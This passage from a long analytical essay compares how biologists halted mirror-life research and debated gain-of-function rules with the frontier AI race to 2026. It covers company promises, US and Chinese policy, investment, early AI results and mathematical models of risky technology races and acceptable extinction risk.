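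Not all scientists who wanted stricter rules were pleased with the policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Lipsitch, now at Stanford, thought it could turn out too loose or too strict. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the board, and the policy gives them until mid-January 2027 to do so.

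The American Society for Microbiology argued that delaying research is also risky. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness" (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This objection is strong against suspending ordinary tuberculosis research but weaker for experiments like those of 2011, whose benefits experts had disputed for 15 years.

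The ban does not cover privately funded research, although an institution that takes federal money has to report such work. It also exempts purely computational research unless it involves countries or organisations that the government considers a concern. The gene-splicing guidelines of the 1970s did not cover privately funded research either, and NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with rules for all biological hazards.

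Policy on gain-of-function research changed between 2017 and 2026 because a pandemic killed millions of people and an administration believed a laboratory had caused it. Nobody had shown in that time that the research's benefits were smaller than its supporters claimed. In 2013 and 2017, when a pandemic from a laboratory was easier to dismiss as unlikely, a promise of better surveillance had been enough to restart the work.

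### How mirror life lost its supporters

The new American ban also covers the creation of mirror organisms. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in northern Virginia to propose bold projects for the US National Science Foundation. They chose mirror bacteria as one of the best. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells, recalled in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The appeal was partly scientific, since trying to make mirror bacteria might teach biologists how cells work and how life began.

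They also expected medical benefits. The body breaks mirror molecules down slowly and has a milder immune response to them, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria might produce these molecules. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the foundation awarded $3 million that year to a project to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Government funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

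Glass later remarked that the 2019 meeting had included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist. A few chemists had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms might be immune to attack by ordinary life, but the idea seemed too remote at the time to worry about. The warning that eventually worked grew out of research by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charity that funds research on catastrophic risks, started paying him to study threats that included mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong.

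Relman consulted immunologists and ecologists, and none could reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group of experts tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. One was Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. She told Ornes she was "embarrassed" not to have raised the danger herself. Glass also joined, and said he began to feel ill as he realised where two decades of his work might lead.

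In December 2024 the group published its warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The group argued that mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences, because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. The 38 signatories could not rule out lethal infections across many species of plants and animals, including humans. Most had been sceptical at first, and some had had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria.

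The scientists who opposed creating mirror bacteria called the benefits limited, because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without the bacteria. They wanted funders to refuse any project that aimed to create mirror organisms, and governments to control a few of the steps toward creating them. They asked for no new restrictions on mirror drugs and said most research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. Patients would therefore lose at most a cheaper way of making some medicines. The scientists lost more, since they had to abandon a project that had excited them for years.

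Agreement spread quickly. In February 2025 biologists met at Asilomar to mark 50 years since the conference on gene splicing. According to a report of the meeting, quoted on a slide shown to the National Academies, "no one argued" that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed that year. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and in March 2026 scientific advisers to the UN secretary-general published a brief on the risks. The American funding ban came in July. No country had yet made creating mirror life illegal, but the signatories did not believe anyone was still trying to create it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

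### The objection that the fear is premature

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, thinks the alarm about mirror life goes far beyond what the science justifies. His group needed nearly four years to make a single large piece of a mirror protein, and a living cell has hundreds or thousands of different components. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) points out that biologists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He proposes using the first such cell as a checkpoint, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make and governments would still have time to act, with more knowledge than they have now.

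Zhu agrees that nobody should create dangerous organisms. His main concern is the research along the way, above all on a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. He expects a mirror ribosome to speed up drug discovery considerably. Adamala would stop before making one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. The two sides disagree mainly about the ribosome, which might do something useful that existing methods do badly, rather than about mirror bacteria, whose benefits are available by other routes.

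Zhu also argues that banning gene cloning long before it produced insulin would have been premature. The history only partly supports this. A permanent ban might well have kept bacterial insulin from patients, but the brief moratorium of 1974, which also came before the technique had any product, did not.

Other scientists question how dangerous mirror life would be. Some point out that certain sugars on the surface of germs already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity. One speaker at a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published in 2026 thought it was too early even to identify ways to reduce the risk.

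Nobody can settle by experiment how dangerous a mirror organism would be without making one, or something close to it. The case for danger rests on what biologists know about immune systems and on tests with single molecules, so the sceptics are right that the worst outcome is uncertain. That uncertainty is a poor reason to build the organism, because the benefits are small and a release might be irreversible, though it is a better reason to let safe research on mirror drugs continue. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts mirror life 10 to 30 years away, which is compatible with both Zhu's checkpoint and the signatories' call to act now.

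### Why one field stopped early

Neither field had large sales to protect, and governments paid for most of the work in both, so the absence of an industry does not explain the difference very well. But by 2011 flu researchers had laboratories, grants, trained staff and finished papers that depended on gain-of-function experiments, while mirror biologists had only early grants and an idea. The promise of flu research was also more urgent, because H5N1 was already killing people and no patients were waiting for a mirror bacterium.

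The insiders also reached different conclusions in the two cases. Fouchier and Kawaoka agreed to pause but kept defending the work, so any tighter rule had to come from outsiders, whom they could accuse of misunderstanding virology. Adamala and Glass said that their own project should end. Nobody could accuse them of ignorance, and few rivals remained to take up the project. Funding also contributed to their change of mind, because a funder had paid people to look for the danger before anyone had a result to defend. In the flu case, the US government commissioned its main study of risks and benefits only after it had stopped funding the work.

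Rivalry was weak in both pathogen research and mirror biology. China and Germany had funded mirror biology alongside the United States, but there is little sign that any of them was hurrying to be first. The warning about mirror life had 38 signatories, including scientists from China, Germany, Japan and India, which made it harder to see as one country's attempt to hold back the others. Being first would also bring little advantage if the organism escaped, since it would threaten its makers and everyone else. A flu pandemic would also threaten the scientists who made the virus, but Fouchier thought the chance of one was negligible.

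Restraint on mirror life could still end. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advises the United States to work with China in particular, because an agreement only among allies might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. Glass worries about companies, and in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* he imagines a future drug firm that promises to build "completely safe" mirror life and keep it contained. Such a firm would have to answer to investors and perhaps patients, unlike the scientists who gave up mirror bacteria in 2024.

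## The promise in the AI race, 2015 to summer 2026

The biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria had a few early grants and no shareholders. By contrast, frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, have promised cures for most diseases and borrowed heavily to deliver them. Their leaders have also said for years that the technology they are building might cause a catastrophe.

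### Founders who wanted to be first

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Its mission was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. They aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Supporters could credit a machine capable of any research with all the results in advance, so the promise didn't depend on any particular product. Google bought the company in 2014.

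OpenAI began partly as an attempt to beat Google. In May 2015 the investor Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, through a lawsuit. That December, OpenAI announced itself as a non-profit that would benefit humanity as a whole. Its 2018 charter said that if a safety-minded rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it.

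OpenAI said it meant to share the benefits of AI, but it also needed billions of dollars for computers. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake. Its need for investors' money grew, and a restructuring in October 2025 removed the cap, letting investors keep a larger share of any profits.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of worries about safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic was promising a winner's advantage to people who would share in it. Those years have nearly passed, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are still overtaking one another.

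### Essays about cures and deadlines

Marc Andreessen made the cost-of-delay argument in its harshest form in his 2023 manifesto. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that any deaths a suppressed AI could have prevented were "a form of murder". He did not estimate the number of deaths or the length of the delay, and he did not count people who might die because AI was developed too quickly. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that Andreessen dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and treats optimism as a moral duty.

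Altman used the promise to argue for building more computing capacity. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might be "a few thousand days" away, and that fixing the climate would eventually seem commonplace. A year later, in *Abundant Intelligence*, he suggested that AI running on ten gigawatts of computing power, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors, might work out how to cure cancer or might tutor every student on earth. Since nobody would want to choose between them, he concluded, "let's go build". He did not explain why a cure would take ten gigawatts.

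Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fuller argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he expected AI, among other things, to help prevent and treat nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminate most cancers. He also thought the human lifespan might double to 150 years.

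His reasoning was that a small number of very talented researchers had made many of biology's most important discoveries, so millions of artificial ones might speed up discovery tenfold. He conceded that experiments on living cells take time and that clinical trials are slow. This is speculation, but readers can check its assumptions as evidence comes in. The deadline is harder to check because, in the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), the 5 to 10 years begin only after "powerful AI" exists. If it arrived in 2027, the promised century of medical progress would be due between 2032 and 2037.

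The same essay contained a plan for winning the AI race, called the "entente strategy". As described in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the AI news site Transformer, democracies would expand their AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming democratic. Countries that refused would face a superior military. Access to the benefits would therefore depend partly on a country's politics, much as nuclear suppliers in practice favoured friendly governments.

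In January 2026 Amodei turned to AI's dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "AI opportunity, not AI risk, is driving many political decisions", although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. He called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain. Even so, he asked only for limited rules until there was evidence to support stronger ones, because regulation can destroy economic value or make a problem worse.

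Later that year, Amodei decided that the evidence now existed, because an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that AI could seriously threaten computer security. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and would let the government block their release. But he worried that slow regulators would delay the medicines AI might produce. He wanted drug agencies to set standards for accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests, so that the agencies could adopt the simulations quickly once they worked. This proposal was more careful than the two-step reactor licence of the 1950s.

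These leaders have acknowledged the danger. In 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%. Going ahead anyway shows risk tolerance, though they don't all give the promised cures as their reason. Anthropic's founders have long argued that others will build powerful AI regardless, so companies that worry about safety should be at the front.

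### What governments did with the promise

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to scrap an order that "hamstrung American AI companies".

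In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Commissioner Libby had made almost the same argument about nuclear power in 1955. In both cases, the promised benefit was enough to support the argument without a foreign rival.

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 linked AI's promised benefits to a race. It predicted a "golden age of human flourishing", and its first line declared a race for "global dominance". Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counts more than 90 federal actions in the plan. The plan directed officials to remove regulatory barriers, speed up permits for data centres and discourage state AI laws, partly by steering federal money away from states with burdensome ones. It also called for some precautions,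 including government tests of frontier models for national security risks and screening of synthetic DNA orders.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, focused more on science. It directed the Energy Department to build an AI platform from the national laboratories' data and supercomputers, and the department promised to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Trump's order compared the effort's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and gave officials 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. It did not loosen the rules for AI companies.

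When companies fought specific rules, they talked about China more than about cures. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, according to Transformer, and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A website funded by Andreessen's investment firm warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, though he gave other reasons. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

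Appeals to the race with China did not always work. In 2025 lobbyists wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and advertisements quoted by Lawfare, a legal website, warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, all with Anthropic's support.

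### Three trillion dollars of commitments

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts four American companies' announced AI spending for 2026 at $650 billion. By October, Fortune's figures for the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta added up to as much as $740 billion.

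The Next Web (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reported a still larger figure for future commitments. The figure is Bloomberg's total of what those four companies and Oracle had agreed to pay for data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years. It includes some things unrelated to AI, but the companies must pay most of it whether or not AI cures any disease.

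A simplified example shows how this discourages a company from slowing down. Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion, of which $35 billion goes on chips that last five years. The chips lose $7 billion of their value each year, and interest at 5% adds $2.5 billion, so the centre costs about $26 million a day before electricity. If it stood idle for six months, the owner would lose nearly $5 billion.

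If the company slowed down, it could still use the building to sell access to its existing models. But if it had borrowed on a forecast that better models would triple its sales, slower progress would threaten its ability to repay. In this form of the promise-requirement cycle, the requirement is a debt, and the bigger the promise to investors, the more a delay costs, even if the existing product is profitable.

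Profit explains this spending better than the promised cures do. Microsoft and Amazon can recover their money if businesses pay for software that writes code and answers questions, even if AI makes no progress against cancer. Some of the forecasters also had money at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that America needed a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China to AGI. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and the publication Transformer reports that it now manages more than $1.5 billion.

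### Whether China is in the race

The main rival explanation for the haste is fear of China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Britain-based researcher on AI risk, argues that the story of a superpower race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. He thinks the actual race is mostly between American companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

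The timing supports his account of how the race began. Altman already wanted to beat Google in 2015, two years before China's national AI plan alarmed Washington. In 2017, according to Transformer, he told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. DARPA's director had invoked competition from Japan in much the same way in 1983.

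Chinese policy offers further support. According to Transformer, the government's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry and public services and does not mention AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials preoccupied with adoption and state control. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) notes that the five-year plan of March 2026 was the first major national policy document to mention AGI. But the mention takes up less than half a sentence, which tells planners to "explore" ways of developing it. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and commenters in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* disagree about which translation is right.

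Readers have interpreted that five-year plan differently. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses the plan's pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other advanced technologies. Both may be right, because a government can want to lead in AI products without betting on superintelligence.

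Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the fullest case on the other side. It traces official interest in general AI to 2017 and quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. It describes a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, founded in 2020, and city programmes that mention AGI by name. Its case is weakest on the AI+ plan, where it infers a commitment to AGI from phrases such as "intelligent agents".

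The behaviour of Chinese companies is stronger evidence of a race. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on AI that improves itself. In September the Beijing company Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan, nearly $5 billion, and earmarked 60% of it for models that help build their successors. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that in two weeks one of Zhipu's models had tripled the output of the system that runs it. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that full self-improvement was still far off and that people reviewed every high-risk change.

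Earlier in 2026, Transformer had cited Zhipu's total funding, about $2 billion, as a sign of how little Chinese companies were investing in AGI. The September round alone was more than twice that, though still tiny compared with American budgets. Part of the gap comes from American restrictions on advanced chips, which began in October 2022. A Chinese company that would gladly join the race may look restrained only because it cannot buy enough chips.

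The American government has also not consistently behaved as if the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Sacks defined winning the race as getting the world to run on American rather than Chinese technology, which makes it a contest for market share. Several of Trump's other officials do not expect AGI soon.

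Fear of China therefore explains Washington's policies better than it explains the companies' haste. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to keep up with Google even if China had no AI industry. But American talk of a race may help create one. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line about global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" might threaten human survival, though *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the journal did not call for slowing down.

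### What AI had delivered by December 2026

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women provides some of the best evidence of a medical benefit from AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) compared breast screening with and without AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this could have been due to chance. Earlier results showed that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%.

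This is a real benefit, but it came from specialised software for reading mammograms. Hospitals did not need AGI to get it, and a slower race between frontier companies would have delayed it little, if at all.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) is closer to what the essays promised. The company's system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, while doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Such a system could save lives if it works as well in hospitals, where patients may leave things out and tests may go wrong. But a correct diagnosis does not help much if the disease has no treatment.

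Progress has been fastest in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. That settles half of a prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November. Five outside experts accepted the proof that month, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, so that part of his forecast has come true.

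None of this has delivered the promised cures for most cancers or the promised lifespan of 150 years. That is weak evidence against Amodei's prediction, since the 5 to 10 years he predicted it would take may not have begun. A computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it down, but Amodei estimates that testing and approving a new drug typically takes seven or eight years. A drug that entered testing when he published *Machines of Loving Grace* would normally reach patients in 2031 or 2032. Safely shortening that process by a year would help those patients as much as discovering the drug a year earlier, without requiring anyone to build a more dangerous AI model.

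## What mathematical models say about large benefits and risky races

If AI could cure most diseases, some danger might be worth accepting to get the cures sooner. Economists and philosophers have built models to work out how much. They have also tried to explain why competing developers may accept more danger than any of them would choose alone. Most of these models allow degrees of care, luck, secrecy or delay, whereas the two developers in the earlier example could only rush or be careful.

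### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

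A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other teams. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. This is less odd than it sounds, because a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Both teams then choose the same *s*, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. But half the time it would have won anyway, and it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level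 when the gain equals the cost:

*se*/*μ* = 1/2, so *s* = *μ*/(2*e*)

In a race between two teams, each team chooses a safety level *s* of *μ*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here *μ* is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, and *e* is the enmity between the teams. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. It falls to 33% at *e* = 0.75 and to zero at *e* = 0.5. At *μ* = 2, skill matters enough that even bitter enemies choose complete safety. Adding teams raises the risk, and with five teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

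Enmity sounds like a feeling, but part of it comes from how the teams divide the benefit. Let success be worth *V* to the winner, let a disaster cost each team *D*, and let *W* be the winner's advantage, here the fraction of *V* that a team misses by coming second. Coming second costs *WV*, and the full distance between success and disaster is *V* + *D*. On the model's scale from 0 to 1, therefore,

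*e* = *WV*/(*V* + *D*)

The table uses this formula to show what a growing promise does to two teams with *μ* = 1.

| Size of the prize | Chance of disaster if the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) | Chance of disaster if the loser gets half (*W* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *V* = *D* | 0% | 0% |
| *V* = 3*D* | 33% | 0% |
| *V* = 9*D* | 44% | 0% |

A promise of dominance raises *W*, and a believable promise to share the benefit lowers it. As in the example of the two developers, a bigger prize increases the danger only if the winner keeps most of it. If the loser gets half, *e* cannot exceed 0.5, so both teams stay careful.

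### What rivals know about each other

This reassuring result depends on the teams not knowing anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with *μ* = 1.

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
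| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Its own and its rival's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows only that it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When both teams know where they stand, the leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but not if its lead is narrow. Lowering enmity also helps less than before. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster stays at about a third even when *e* is close to zero, because the scores are then so close that a very small cut in safety can decide who wins.

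In this model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add a "decisiveness" *m*, which sets how much a lead in the score is worth. A team that leads by an amount *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

For a lead of 0.1, this is 52% when *m* = 1, 65% when *m* = 6 and 99% when *m* = 50. Races generally become more dangerous as *m* rises, because cutting corners is more likely to succeed.

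Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, but both cut corners on safety if they learn they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is safer than secrecy when luck matters a lot. Openness can be more dangerous when luck matters little and enmity is high, and in the example they plot, the change occurs at *m* = 6. Sharing news of progress may therefore help early in a field's development but do harm late, when rivals are close and know what remains to be done. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each side's own precautions then protect it less.

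They illustrate the model with cases such as the American missile programme of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can cause haste, but weaker evidence for the model, because building many missiles quickly is not the same as making them less safe.

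### How much risk faster growth could justify

Judging whether a race leads to too much danger requires some idea of how much would be acceptable without one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a single decision-maker choosing for everyone. Each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a growth rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of ending humanity. It is worth continuing as long as

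*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States, since economists commonly value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000 per person.

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and *δ* is 1%. The left side of the condition is then 6%, so the first year is worth the risk. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. They should stop using AI when *v* reaches 10. If *δ* is 2%, the left side is 12% from the beginning and they should not start. Whether to start therefore depends on which value of *δ* is used, and Jones calls both values "completely made up".

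How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's.

- If *γ* = 1, then *v* = 6 + ln *c*. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer, after 40 years of 10% growth. The chance of extinction by then is 33%.
- If *γ* = 2, then *v* = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.
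- If *γ* = 3, then *v* = 6.5*c*² − 0.5. It reaches 10 when people are 27% richer, after about two and a half years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

In a second version, society faces the whole risk when it first adopts AI. If humanity survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

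| Risk aversion *γ* | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In Jones's model with *γ* = 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone. Longer life has no such limit in the model. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes a 1% annual death rate, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth about a third more. People would accept a 25% chance of losing everything for that gain alone, because a 75% chance of a future worth a third more has the same expected value as the future they already have.

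By this reasoning, the kind of benefit promised matters more than its size. Cheap goods and new industries justify very little risk of extinction. Amodei's promise of a 150-year lifespan could justify much more risk, if the promise is true and only the dangerous technology can fulfil it.

### The cost of delay in numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the cost-of-delay argument to everyone now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

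(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but Bostrom also considers waiting. Let *P* be the chance of catastrophe, and suppose safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. In his model, about 1 person in 40 dies during each year of waiting and so misses the chance of a very long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in *P* is larger than about (1 − *P*)/40. At *P* = 50%, a year of research lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, well above the 1.25 points needed to justify waiting. At *P* = 5%, launching is better, because a year of research lowers the risk by only half a point and about 2.4 points would be needed.

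The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give an optimal wait before launch of 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%. If safety research makes no progress, launching immediately is best even at a risk of 95%. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the wait from a 20% starting risk to 2.6 years. With that discount rate and no progress in safety research, never launching is best at a risk of 50% or more.

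Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of short delays. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 1 person in 130. With that rate, the same formula implies that people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, that would take some 11 years instead of eight months. His other assumptions put the best delay between those two figures, because today's population would age while it waited.

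He also considers developing the technology quickly and then pausing before release. This works well in his model because he assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once researchers can study the finished system. In the scenarios he tabulates, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, and the best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years. If safety research doesn't speed up as assumed, developing quickly will have left less time for it. The plan also requires the developer to hold back a finished product while rivals catch up.

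### Future people, consent and safer delays

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all later generations, and many living people care about them. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble.

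In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defended the calculation as one part of a fuller moral view, and the paper says that the calculation alone implies no particular policy. It also cites his earlier finding that very long delays can be right if one counts future generations and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. The acceptable delay therefore depends heavily on whether one counts future generations. Bostrom makes that moral choice before doing any arithmetic, and politicians who hear about the 97% figure may not be told about it.

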